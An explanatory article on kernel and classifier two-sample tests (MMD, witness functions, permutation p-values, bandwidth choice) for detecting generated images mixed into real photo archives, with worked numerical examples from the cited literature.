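# Two-sample tests for finding generated images mixed into a real dataset

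## The problem and the tools: suspect sets, kernels and witness functions

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. Biologists use such tests to check whether two laboratories measure the same tissue in the same way, and the tests also work on images. In that case, the reference set contains photographs known to be real, and the suspect set contains images of uncertain origin, some of which may have come from a generative model. The test compares the two sets as wholes, and a related calculation then scores each image by how strongly it reflects the difference between them.

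Amateur bird photographers upload their sightings to archives such as the Macaulay Library, iNaturalist and Brazil's WikiAves, and scientists use these records to learn where species live and how they move. According to The Next Web, researchers writing in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* have found several hundred suspect AI images across the three archives, and the true number is unknown. Edited photos are more common than pictures generated from scratch. A birder asks an AI tool to remove a branch or sharpen a blur, and the model rebuilds the bird and wipes out the marks that identify it. Particle, a science site, reports that one innocent touch-up on iNaturalist led to a false first record of a red-winged blackbird in Brazil.

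Inspecting images one at a time does not help much. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing. A test that pools weak evidence over thousands of images can succeed even if no single image looks wrong.

### The mixture and the two errors

Let p be the distribution of real images, meaning how often each kind of picture turns up. Let g be the distribution of the generator's output, and let δ, the fake fraction, be the share of generated images in the suspect set. An image from the suspect set then follows the distribution

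q = (1 − δ)p + δg.

Each image in the suspect set is a real photograph with probability 1 − δ and a generated one with probability δ. If the set has 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, about fifty are fake. The tester does not know δ or which images are fake. The distribution g can cover retouched photographs as well as wholly synthetic ones, or the output of several generators.

The formula relies on the real photographs in the suspect set following the same p as the reference set. If those photographs were taken with different cameras or in a different season, q differs from p even when the suspect set contains no fakes.

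The null hypothesis is that p = q. In the mixture this holds when δ = 0 or when g = p, meaning the generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly. In the second case, no two-sample test can detect the generated images.

A two-sample test computes a single number from the two sets, the test statistic, which tends to grow as the sets differ more, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. A false alarm (Type I error) is an alarm when p = q, and a missed detection (Type II error) is no alarm when p and q differ. The level of the test is an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm. The tester picks the level in advance, typically 5%, and sets the threshold to match, usually by shuffling the set labels many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. The power is the chance of an alarm when p and q differ, so a test with 80% power misses a real difference one time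 in five.

The tester sets the level but not the power, which depends on δ, the generator, the number of images and the choice of statistic. This makes a failure to reject hard to interpret. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with a distribution q that picks at random from a stored set of m² images drawn from p. More than half the time, m draws from q contain no repeats, and they are then indistinguishable from m fresh draws from p. So no test can guarantee good power at a fixed sample size against every possible difference. A sensible test can still be consistent, meaning that its power approaches 1 as both sets grow.

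### A verdict on the set, a score for the image

An alarm applies to the suspect set as a whole and does not identify which images are generated. A test can raise an alarm even when no single image can be identified as generated, and it can fail to raise one even when some images can be.

Suppose 50% of real bird photographs and 70% of a generator's images show the bird facing left, and half of a suspect set of 1,000 images came from the generator. About 600 birds in the suspect set then face left, compared with about 500 in a reference set of 1,000 real photographs, a gap of more than four standard errors. But a left-facing bird in the suspect set has only a 58% chance of being fake, compared with 50% for an image picked at random. This feature alone therefore gives good evidence that the set contains fakes, but almost none about which images are fake.

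The reverse confusion, treating a ranking as evidence that the set contains fakes, is probably more dangerous in practice. Any scoring rule ranks some image highest, even in a set with no fakes. Unless a test has also flagged the set, the ranking only lists the images that differ most.

Particle physicists have the same problem when they look for traces of an unknown particle among ordinary collisions, and they use the same mixture equation. Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, distinguishes observations that are unusual under the reference distribution from those that contribute to the whole sample's departure from it. An ordinary-looking image can contribute because the suspect set contains too many like it, while a strange image that stands alone may contribute nothing. This distinction matters for the bird archives because a genuine photograph of a rare vagrant is also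 unusual.

### Kernel, MMD and witness function

Both the verdict and the scores need a way to say how alike two images are. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that does this. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the images, taken as lists of pixel values or of features from a neural network, and σ is the bandwidth. Identical images score 1. At a distance of one bandwidth the similarity is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01, so σ is the scale on which "similar" fades into "unrelated".

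The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, turns these similarities into a distance between distributions. With x and x′ drawn from p, and y and y′ drawn from q, its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the two sets come from the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to the other set as to its own, and the terms cancel. If the distributions differ, similarity within the sets outweighs similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when p = q (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016, *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*), so any difference will show with enough data.

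The witness function is the matching score for a single image t:

w(t) = average similarity of t to the suspect set − average similarity of t to the reference set.

Lloyd and Ghahramani, in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, point out that this is the difference between two density estimates. Put a small bump at each suspect image and another at each reference image, average each set of bumps into a landscape, and subtract. The witness is high where suspect images are crowded and reference images sparse. (In spaces with many dimensions such density estimates become very noisy, which is why Lloyd and Ghahramani compress their data before reading the witness.)

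Four points on a line are enough to work both out by hand. Let the reference set be {0, 2}, the suspect set {1, 4}, and the bandwidth 1. Each point has similarity 1 to itself, and points at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 have similarities 0.607, 0.135, 0.011 and 0.0003.

| Point | Set | Average similarity to suspect set | Average similarity to reference set | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reference | 0.303 | 0.568 | −0.264 |
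| 2 | reference | 0.371 | 0.568 | −0.197 |
| 1 | suspect | 0.506 | 0.607 | −0.101 |
| 4 | suspect | 0.506 | 0.068 | +0.438 |

(The last digit can be off by one from rounding.) The point at 4 gets the highest score, and the point at 1, which sits between the two reference points, gets a negative one. For the MMD, the average similarity is 0.57 within the reference set, 0.51 within the suspect set and 0.34 between them, so MMD² = 0.57 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.40. The witness scores come from the same similarities and give the same result. They average 0.17 over the suspect points and −0.23 over the reference points, a difference of 0.40. This holds in general. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) describes the MMD statistic as a difference in expectations of the witness function.

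Counting each point's similarity to itself biases the estimate upward. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased version that leaves out these self-pairs. Here it comes to 0.135 + 0.011 − 0.674 = −0.53. A squared distance cannot be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is zero. The two formulas give 0.40 and −0.53 for the same four points, which suggests that four points are too few to establish much.

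Self-similarity also distorts the individual scores. Nearly all of the suspect average for the point at 4 (0.500 out of 0.506) comes from its similarity to itself. Without that term, its score drops from 0.438 to 0.011 − 0.068 = −0.057, and the apparent evidence against it disappears. If we add a third suspect point at 5 and again leave out self-similarity, the point at 4 scores 0.24 and the point at 5 scores 0.30, because each has a neighbour in the suspect set and none in the reference set. Dorigo recommends this leave-one-out version for the same reason, since a lone outlier otherwise gets a small positive score from its similarity to itself. The distortion is inversely proportional to the size of the suspect set, so it matters most in small sets.

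Since q − p = δ(g − p), the witness is proportional to the fake fraction δ, and MMD² is proportional to δ². At δ = 0.1, the witness is a tenth as large as it would be for an all-fake suspect set, and MMD² is a hundredth as large. With unlimited data, ranking the images by witness value would give the same order for every δ above zero. With finite data, the sampling noise does not shrink along with δ, so when δ is small the noise can make both the test result and the ranking unreliable.

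### Classifiers as scorers, and the sign convention

Another way to score images is to train a neural network on half the data to predict whether each image comes from the reference set (label 0) or the suspect set (label 1), then run it on the other half. For each image the network outputs a logit, the log-odds that the image belongs to the suspect set. The network can learn only which kinds of image are more common in the suspect set, not which images are fake, because no image is labelled "fake" and, if δ is small, most of the suspect images are real photographs. The witness function also measures which kinds of image are more common in the suspect set, so Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, call the logit a witness function and use the difference between its averages over the two sets as a test statistic. The classifier's accuracy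 is also a valid statistic, but it reduces each logit to a binary prediction, and *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) reports that continuous scores allow higher power.

The classifier logit and the kernel witness can rank images differently. With equally large sets, an ideal classifier's logit is log(q/p), while the kernel witness follows a smoothed version of the difference q − p. Suppose pictures of the same kind are nearly identical, and the kernel similarity between kinds A and B is near zero. Kind A makes up 40% of real images and 60% of generated ones, while kind B makes up 0.1% of real images and 10% of generated ones. With δ = 0.1, the witness is about 0.02 for kind A and 0.01 for kind B, so it ranks A higher. But only one in seven suspect images of kind A is fake, compared with eleven in twelve of kind B. The logit correctly ranks B higher. Dorigo derives that the best possible ranking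 follows g/p, and log(q/p) rises with g/p. A real classifier only approximates that ratio from limited data, so this example does not settle which score works better on actual images.

In what follows, a high score means that an image looks fake because the suspect set is over-represented around it. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. Gretton and colleagues subtract the second sample from the first, so a high value marks a real-looking image when the reference set comes first. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) also uses p minus q, and Cheng and Cloninger's logit estimates log(p/q). Dorigo's witness has the same sign as the one here, as do Lloyd and Ghahramani's digit pictures, where peaks mark what the model produces too often. Flipping the sign does not affect the test's result, but it turns a list of likely fakes into a list of the images least likely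 to be fake.

### What the tester holds

In the simplest case, the tester has only the reference set and the suspect set, and must use the suspect set both to learn what fakes look like and to test whether it contains any. An archive is in this position if it doesn't know which tools its contributors used.

Sometimes the tester also has labelled output from the suspected generator, for instance because the model is public. Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*. They compute the witness from known fakes and known real images, average it over the unlabelled batch, and check how far that average has moved from the level typical of real images towards the level typical of fakes. (They write the fake fraction as ν and use δ for the smallest fraction the test should detect.) Their statistic leaves out the similarities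 among the unlabelled images, which are very noisy when the batch is small, so the test can work with far fewer suspect images. However, it depends on having the right generator. If the labelled fakes come from one model and the planted ones from another, the witness may pick out features that the planted images do not share.

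## A small cluster hidden in a bell curve: permutation and the cost of a small fraction

Cheng and Cloninger built a test case in which every "image" is a single number. Reference points come from N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suspect points come from

q = (1 − δ) N(0, 1) + δ N(3, 1/16),

so a share δ of them comes from a second, much narrower bell curve centred at 3, with a standard deviation of a quarter. The narrow curve plays the part of the generator g. The authors set δ = 0.08 and test 100 points from each side, which puts about eight planted points in the suspect set.

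Ordinary points rarely reach 3. Beyond 2.5, we expect about 0.6 points from the reference set and 8.4 from the suspect set. The difference would be easy to detect for a tester who knew to look there, but the tester doesn't, and cruder comparisons do badly. For instance, the planted points raise the suspect mean by 0.24, while the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of about 0.16.

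### Shuffling the labels

How large a statistic gets by chance depends on p, which nobody can write down for photographs. A permutation test gets the answer from the data:

1. Compute the statistic on the two sets as they stand.
2. Pool all the points and deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Recompute the statistic on the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and take as the threshold the value that only 5% of the recomputed statistics exceed.

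With four points a side, one can do this in full. Let the reference set be {−1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 1.1} and the suspect set {−0.6, 0.8, 2.9, 3.2}, so that two suspect points sit in the planted cluster. As the statistic, take the suspect mean minus the reference mean, which is 1.575. Eight points split into two labelled sets of four in 70 ways, and seven of those splits give a difference of at least 1.575:

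| Suspect set under the split | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 2.425 |
| 0.4, 1.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 2.225 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 2.9, 3.2 | 2.075 |
| −0.3, 1.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 1.875 |
| −0.3, 0.8, 2.9, 3.2 | 1.725 |
| −0.6, 1.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 1.725 |
| −0.6, 0.8, 2.9, 3.2 (the actual one) | 1.575 |

The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the actual split's, here 7/70 = 0.10. The test therefore does not reject at the 5% level, even though half the suspect set is fake. The smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, and it requires the suspect set to hold the four largest values. For the MMD the smallest possible p-value is twice as large, because swapping the two sets gives another split with the same MMD.

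### Why the false-alarm rate is exact

If p = q, all eight values are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable: given the eight numbers, each of the 70 labellings is equally likely to be the real one. A test that raises an alarm for the top three splits therefore has a false-alarm rate of exactly 3/70, or 4.3%. This argument works for any statistic and any sample size, and it doesn't require knowing the distribution of photographs.

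The permutation test's false-alarm rate is not exactly 5% here, because 5% of 70 splits is 3.5. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the rate never exceeds the chosen level, and that without ties it equals the level only at multiples of one over the number of distinct splits. To reach exactly 5%, a tester can flip a fair coin to decide whether to raise an alarm when the observed split ranks fourth. In practice, the shortfall matters only for tiny sets.

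Their proof also needs the shuffles to form a group, meaning roughly that one allowed shuffle followed by another is again an allowed shuffle. This rules out "balanced" shuffles, which put equal numbers from each original set into each new set, even though they seem to represent no difference more cleanly. Balanced shuffles leave out the arrangements that most resemble the actual one, so the actual one looks more unusual than it is. In the example, only two of the 36 balanced splits reach 1.575, which would give a p-value of 0.056 instead of 0.10.

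With 100 points a side there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ splits, so testers draw a random sample of them. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles that reach the actual value) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The added ones count the actual labelling, which is itself one of the possible shuffles. Leaving them out is a common mistake that raises the false-alarm rate, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. When p = q, the number of shuffles that reach the actual value is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to the total number of shuffles. With 20 shuffles, the uncorrected p-value is therefore at or below 0.05 in 2 cases out of 21, a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, so the error hardly matters for a single test.

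It matters a lot for many tests. Phipson and Smyth's own case is a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, in which about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differs, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. An archive that tested 30,000 contributors one by one would accuse about 30 honest people with apparent certainty. (When random shuffles can repeat, the corrected formula slightly overstates the exact p-value, but with 10⁵⁸ splits the difference is negligible.)

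### Scores learned on separate data

A permutation test whose statistic uses a neural network can run a thousand shuffles without retraining the network, provided the network was trained on data separate from the test points. Cheng and Cloninger's classifier runs once on the test half and gives each test point a fixed number, its logit. If p = q, the logits are exchangeable for the same reason the points are, so each shuffle only has to reassign the logits to the two samples and subtract one average from the other. Similarly, a kernel test computes the similarities between all pairs of points once, and each shuffle only adds them up differently.

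With a fixed score, the test can also be run without shuffling. Kübler and colleagues point out that the difference between two averages of a fixed function is approximately normal in large samples, so the test can reject when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The threshold is one-sided because the training half already determines which direction counts as suspicious. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) also learns its witness on one split and holds it fixed on the other, and argues that a two-sided test would waste the information about direction. But the normal threshold is an approximation, and when a score depends on a handful of extreme points, as it does here, I expect permutation to be safer. It also adds very little computation.

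### How the guarantee fails

The most common failure is probably tuning the test on the same points it tests. If the tester in the four-point example had no direction in mind, computed the difference both ways and compared the larger one with the 70 one-way values, the test would alarm on six splits instead of three, doubling the false-alarm rate to 8.6%. A neural network has far more freedom than a choice of sign. If it trains on the tested points, it can memorise their labels, and then the actual labelling scores higher than nearly every shuffle even when both sets are real. The tester can avoid this by repeating the whole procedure, including the tuning, for every shuffle, or by tuning on separate data. Tuning on separate data takes less computation and lets the tester search as much as they like within the training half, but it leaves fewer images for the test.

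Near-duplicates break the guarantee even if nobody tunes anything. Birders often upload a burst of frames of the same bird. If a suspect set of 100 real photographs consists of 25 scenes in four nearly identical frames each, its average score varies as much as an average of 25 independent images. Shuffling it with a reference set of 100 unrelated photographs scatters the copies over both sets, so the shuffled averages show only the much smaller variation of 100 independent images. By a rough calculation, a nominal 5% test then has a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

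Subtler forms of dependence also cause excess false alarms. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, studied adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to fool a classifier. They made one collection by attacking each photograph four times, and another by attacking the photographs used to train the target classifier, which ties the altered images to one another through the classifier. In both collections, an MMD test with an optimised Gaussian kernel and ordinary shuffling raised false alarms more than 5% of the time. A standard measure of dependence was at most 14% higher in these collections than among natural photographs, so even dependence that looks mild can cause too many false alarms.

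Their remedy is the wild bootstrap. The MMD² estimate is an average of contributions, one for each pair of positions i and j in the samples. Rather than shuffle labels, the wild bootstrap multiplies each contribution by Wᵢ × Wⱼ, where the W's are random numbers with mean zero, and recomputes the average many times. Each W resembles the one before it:

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) εₜ,

where εₜ is fresh random noise and l sets how far the resemblance extends. Neighbouring images then rise and fall together in the resampled statistic, as dependent images do in the real one. Gao and colleagues found that this brought the false-alarm rate back to normal.

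The price is that the exact guarantee becomes an approximate one for large samples. The method also seems to need an ordering in which related images sit near each other, which an archive sorted by uploader and time has and a scrambled folder does not. For bursts, keeping one frame per scene is simpler. (The published algorithm also divides by the number of shuffles without the added ones, so it can return a p-value of zero.)

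### What a small fraction costs

Calibration does nothing for power, which falls quickly as δ shrinks. MMD² is a double average in which the difference q − p = δ(g − p) appears twice, and this is where its factor of δ² comes from:

MMD²(p, q) = ∬ (q − p)(x) k(x, y) (q − p)(y) dx dy = δ² MMD²(p, g).

In the bell-curve example, MMD²(p, g) is 1.363 for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, which is close to the median distance between points. Multiplying by 0.08² gives 0.0087, which matches the value Cheng and Cloninger report for the mixture.

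When p = q, the chance fluctuations of the MMD² estimate shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points a side. For the signal δ² MMD²(p, g) to stand out, n has to grow like 1/δ². A fixed score leads to the same rule. Let the signal be the average score of suspect points minus the average score of reference points, and let the spread be the square root of the two sets' score variances added together. The formula of Kübler and colleagues then says, for equal sets and a 5% level, that

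power ≈ Φ(√n × signal/spread − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The signal is proportional to δ, so if the spread stays put, halving δ requires four times as many points.

The spread doesn't quite stay put, however, because the planted points contribute to it. Here is what the formula gives for 80% power with two fixed scores, the Gaussian witness with bandwidth 1 and a plain rule that scores a point 1 if it lies beyond 2.5 and 0 otherwise:

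| Fake fraction δ | Points a side, Gaussian witness | Points a side, cut at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 140 | 85 |
| 4% | 430 | 200 |
| 2% | 1,440 | 510 |
| 1% | 5,190 | 1,430 |
| 0.1% | 466,000 | 87,000 |

Going from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the Gaussian figure by 90, close to the factor of 100 expected from the 1/δ² rule. But going from 8% to 4% with the cut multiplies the requirement by only 2.4. Few ordinary points lie beyond 2.5, so at 8% almost all the spread comes from the planted points, and n grows more like 1/δ. The growth becomes quadratic as δ falls towards the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged as fakes, here 0.6%. A score that rarely flags real images as fakes therefore needs fewer images at every δ, and the quadratic growth starts at a smaller δ.

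### Three scores for the same cluster

Cheng and Cloninger use the signal-to-spread ratio to compare three witness functions, each in the form it would take with unlimited data. They get 0.2075 for the Gaussian kernel witness, 0.2594 for classifier accuracy and 0.2714 for the classifier logit. Accuracy counts as a witness because, with sets of equal size, using it amounts to replacing each logit with its sign.

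The order follows from the shapes of the functions. The table rescales each score so that it is 0 for a point at 0 and 1 for a point at 3, taking the Gaussian bandwidth as 1:

| Position of the point | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian witness | 0.27 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Sign of the logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1 |

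A kernel with bandwidth 1 blurs a cluster whose standard deviation is only 0.25. Points at 2 get two-thirds of the full score, although practically no planted point lies there. Even points at −2 get a quarter of it, because the witness is lowest where the reference set is densest and climbs back towards zero on both sides. All this variation among ordinary points is noise, and it accounts for about half the variance of the Gaussian score. (A narrower kernel would blur less; how to pick the bandwidth is a separate problem.)

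The other two scores, the sign and the logit, are flat over the bulk of the bell curve and differ only near the cluster. The sign jumps at about 2.3, where a point is equally likely to come from either set, so it gives a point just past 2.3 as much weight as a point at 3. The logit gives a point just past 2.3 almost no weight, and gives more weight as the evidence gets stronger.

Cheng and Cloninger attribute the larger variance of the accuracy test to the jump itself. I think the position of the jump matters more. The plain cut at 2.5 also jumps, but its ratio is 0.270, almost the same as the logit's. The best possible score for this problem, (q − p)/(q + p), has a ratio of only about 0.274, so there is little left to gain.

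### What the tests achieved

The experiment used 200 training points and 200 test points, each split evenly between the two sets. The classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It was trained 20 times, and the power of each trained network was estimated from 400 test runs. The Gaussian tests don't use the training points, so the experiment also included two versions of them that test on all 400 points. The values in the predicted column below come from putting the ideal ratios into the power formula with n = 100.

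| Test | Predicted power | Mean power | Median power | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian MMD, median bandwidth | 67% | 19% | 20% | 2 |
| Classifier accuracy | 83% | 20% | 18% | 10 |
| Classifier logit | 86% | 78% | 84% | 21 |
| Gaussian MMD, all 400 points | – | 47% | 47% | 2 |
| Gaussian MMD, all 400 points, best bandwidth | – | 57% | 57% | 2 |

So the ratios predict the order roughly correctly, but the sizes of the gaps are far off: accuracy should trail the logit by three points, but it trails by nearly sixty.

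This is probably because the ratios describe ideal functions, whereas the network had to learn its function from about eight planted points. Over the bulk of the bell curve the true log-odds are only about −0.08, so a small training error can flip the sign for a large share of ordinary points. The accuracy test then counts each of those points as a full vote for "suspect". The logit test is barely affected, because the logits at those points are still small.

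The Gaussian test falls short of its prediction for a different reason. The formula assumes the witness is already known, but the test estimates the witness from the same 200 points it is applied to.

The Gaussian test reaches only 57% power here, less than the logit, even when its bandwidth is chosen after seeing which gives the most power, which a real tester cannot do. But a small, narrow cluster far from the centre is close to the ideal case for a density ratio. In two companion experiments with no planted cluster, where the suspect distribution was shifted sideways or slightly widened, the Gaussian tests on all the data beat the classifiers, most clearly for the shift.

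The logit test is also unreliable at this sample size. A standard deviation of 21 points around a median of 84% means that some of the 20 networks did much worse than the typical one, and a tester who trains only one network can't easily tell whether it is one of those. More training data helps. In a related experiment, with 10% of the suspect points in two small clusters at −3 and 4, Cheng and Cloninger trained networks 40 times at each training size and measured how well they separated the two distributions. With 512 hidden units, the average rose from 0.030 with 250 training points to 0.051 with 4,000, and the standard deviation fell from 0.012 to 0.001. But if the total number of images is fixed, training on more of them leaves fewer for testing.

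## Generated digits against MNIST: how the bandwidth decides what the test sees

The Gaussian scores for the bell curve used a bandwidth of about 1, a choice that is easy to check by plotting the points on a line. Photographs have too many dimensions to plot that way, so testers usually pick the bandwidth by a rule of thumb. Early experiments on generated digits show how much the result depends on the bandwidth.

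### Looking for faults in early generators

In 2015 Lloyd and Ghahramani applied the witness function to generative models because a critic using it doesn't have to decide in advance which fault to look for. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early generative network with one layer of 500 hidden units, on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They then drew 3,000 digits from it. The whole suspect set was generated (δ = 1), which is much easier to detect than a set that is only partly fake.

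They compressed every image to two numbers and, for each of the ten digits, tested the generated images against real ones. All ten p-values were below 0.001. To see what was wrong, they searched for the highest points of the witness function and displayed the digits closest to them. The 2 and the 3 among these looked much alike.

One badly trained network could explain that, so they trained 1,500 networks from different random starts and took one digit from each. The p-values were again all below 0.001, and the peaks now included a 0 where the network should have drawn a 7, and a 5 in place of an 8. Isolated outliers do not produce such peaks. In a warm-up example, they fitted a bell curve to 66 measurements of the speed of light while ignoring two outliers, and the test returned a p-value of about 0.5 even though the curve could not account for those two points. The peaks therefore point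 to mistakes that many of the 1,500 networks share.

A deep belief network, which stacks several such layers, did better. With 3,000 digits, the p-values stayed below 0.001 for eight of the ten digit classes, but were 0.010 for the 7 and 0.150 for the 4. The peaks no longer showed mistaken identities, except perhaps for a peculiar 1, but the 2, 3, 7 and 8 looked ghosted, with strokes that faded in and out. The digits at the witness's lowest points, which the network produced too rarely, had no ghosting.

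Lloyd and Ghahramani used cross-validation to choose the bandwidth that gave the best density estimate for held-out images. This suits a witness function meant for people to interpret, but it isn't designed to find the bandwidth that best separates the two sets.

### The kernel at three bandwidths

For images in pure black and white, the squared distance between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ. Suppose two near-copies of one picture differ in 4 pixels, two slanted 1s in 64, and two unrelated digits in 144. The Gaussian kernel then gives these similarities:

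| Pair of images | Distance | Bandwidth 2 | Bandwidth 12 | Bandwidth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 2 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| Two slanted 1s | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 0.9968 |
| Two unrelated digits | 12 | 0.00000002 | 0.61 | 0.9928 |

At bandwidth 2, only near-copies count as similar. At still smaller bandwidths, each image is similar only to itself. The average similarity is then 1/n within each set of n images and 0 between the sets, so the biased MMD² estimate is 2/n for the actual labelling and for every shuffle. The p-value is therefore 1 whatever the images contain.

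At bandwidth 100 all the similarities crowd together just below 1. What remains of the MMD comes from the first term of the expansion k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ². The average squared distance within the reference set is twice that set's total variance, and likewise for the suspect set. Between the sets it is the sum of the two variances plus the squared distance between the means. In the MMD formula the variances cancel, which leaves

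MMD² ≈ ‖mean of q − mean of p‖² / σ².

*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves this limit for data on a line. For images, the mean is the blurred picture you get by averaging all the images. A test with a very wide kernel can barely detect a generator that gets this blur right but draws the wrong individual digits. In practice, finite samples cause problems at both ends of the bandwidth range. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compared a mixture of bell curves with a single bell curve of the same mean and covariance, and got poor results when the bandwidth was too low or too high.

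### The median rule

The usual rule of thumb sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of images in the two sets pooled together. In the table that is 12, if most pairs are unrelated digits, and the typical pair then always has similarity e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The rule avoids both extremes and needs no training data. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, traced it back only as far as 2009 and noted that little theory supported it. (Some authors halve the squared median first, so "the median bandwidth" can differ by a factor of 1.4 between two papers.)

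The median rule measures how much images vary overall, but real and generated images may differ on another scale. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) estimates that the squared median bandwidth is about twice the total variance of the data. Garreau and colleagues compared the median bandwidth with the bandwidth that gives the test the most power, using pairs of one-dimensional bell curves. The two were nearly equal when the curves' means were far apart, but the median bandwidth was too wide when the curves differed in variance.

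Sutherland and colleagues demonstrated a clearer failure of the median rule on a synthetic dataset called Blobs. The reference distribution is a 5 × 5 grid of round clusters in the plane, each with standard deviation 1, with centres 10 apart. The suspect distribution has the same grid, but its clusters are stretched along a diagonal. Most pairs of points lie in different clusters, so the median distance reflects the size of the grid, but the distributions differ only within clusters. With 500 points from each distribution, 30 candidate bandwidths and 100 repetitions, the median rule always chose too wide a bandwidth.

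The median rule can also make the bandwidth too narrow. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) works through a case with heavy-tailed data and a Laplace kernel, where the best bandwidth for a large MMD grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but the median bandwidth grows only with √d. For 784 pixels, that would make the median bandwidth 28 times too narrow.

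Recent measurements on real data are consistent with these results. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, took features that neural networks had extracted from music, audio and images, altered one of two samples in a known way, and ran the tests with 780 items in each sample. With the bandwidth set by the median rule, the tests detected a small shift of the mean in every run. They detected a rotation, which keeps the mean and the total variance but changes which features vary together, in at most 4 of 20 runs.

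In music and audio, narrowing the kernel to a squared bandwidth of 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance let the test detect the rotation in 18 to 20 of 20 runs. At 0.01 times the median, the test missed even the mean shift in at least 16 of the 20 runs. For image features, no single Gaussian bandwidth worked well at that sample size, and the best one detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. With the median rule, the test detected the rotation in every run once each sample had 10,000 images, so for a large archive the rule's main drawback may be the number of images it requires rather than missed detections.

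### Choosing the bandwidth by power

A better rule starts from the probability of an alarm. Let there be n images in each set. When p = q, the MMD² estimate fluctuates on a scale of 1/n, so the test raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds c/n, where permutation supplies c. When p and q differ, the estimate is approximately normal around the true MMD², with a standard deviation of σ₁/√n. The chance that it exceeds c/n is therefore

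power ≈ Φ( √n × MMD²/σ₁ − c/(√n × σ₁) ).

The quantity σ₁² is four times the sum of the witness's variance over the reference images and its variance over the suspect images. MMD²/σ₁ is therefore half the signal-to-spread ratio of a fixed witness. The factor of two arises because sampling error enters twice, through the averages and through the witness, which is estimated from the same images.

As n grows, the first term inside Φ grows and the second shrinks, so for large samples the best kernel is the one with the largest MMD²/σ₁. This ratio is the power criterion, computed as the MMD² estimate divided by its estimated standard deviation. Both parts are sums over the kernel similarities, so the criterion is differentiable and gradient steps can improve the bandwidth.

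An older approach chose the bandwidth that maximised the MMD² estimate, ignoring the noise in the estimate, which also changes with the bandwidth. On Blobs, Sutherland and colleagues found that the bandwidths chosen this way fell into two groups, one of them in a region where the test had little power. The estimate varied much more from sample to sample there, so it was sometimes large by chance. This probably happens with wide kernels because they respond to how many points land in each cluster, which is 20 give or take 4 when 500 points are spread over 25 clusters. The power criterion never chose those bandwidths, and the resulting tests had close to the best possible power.

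A test can also separate two sets perfectly when MMD² is small, if the noise is very low, so a small value does not show that a generator is good.

The planted cluster in the bell curve shows that even the criterion needs care. These are the values for δ = 0.08:

| Bandwidth | MMD² | MMD²/σ₁ | MMD² divided by its standard deviation under p = q, 100 points a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0048 | 0.125 | 0.6 |
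| 1 | 0.0087 | 0.105 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.086 | 1.9 |

Each column has its largest value in a different row. MMD² is largest at a bandwidth of 1. The power criterion is largest at 0.25, the width of the cluster, because a narrow kernel blurs the cluster least. But with 100 points in each sample, each point has so few neighbours within a narrow kernel that chance fluctuations exceed the MMD², and the wide kernel does better.

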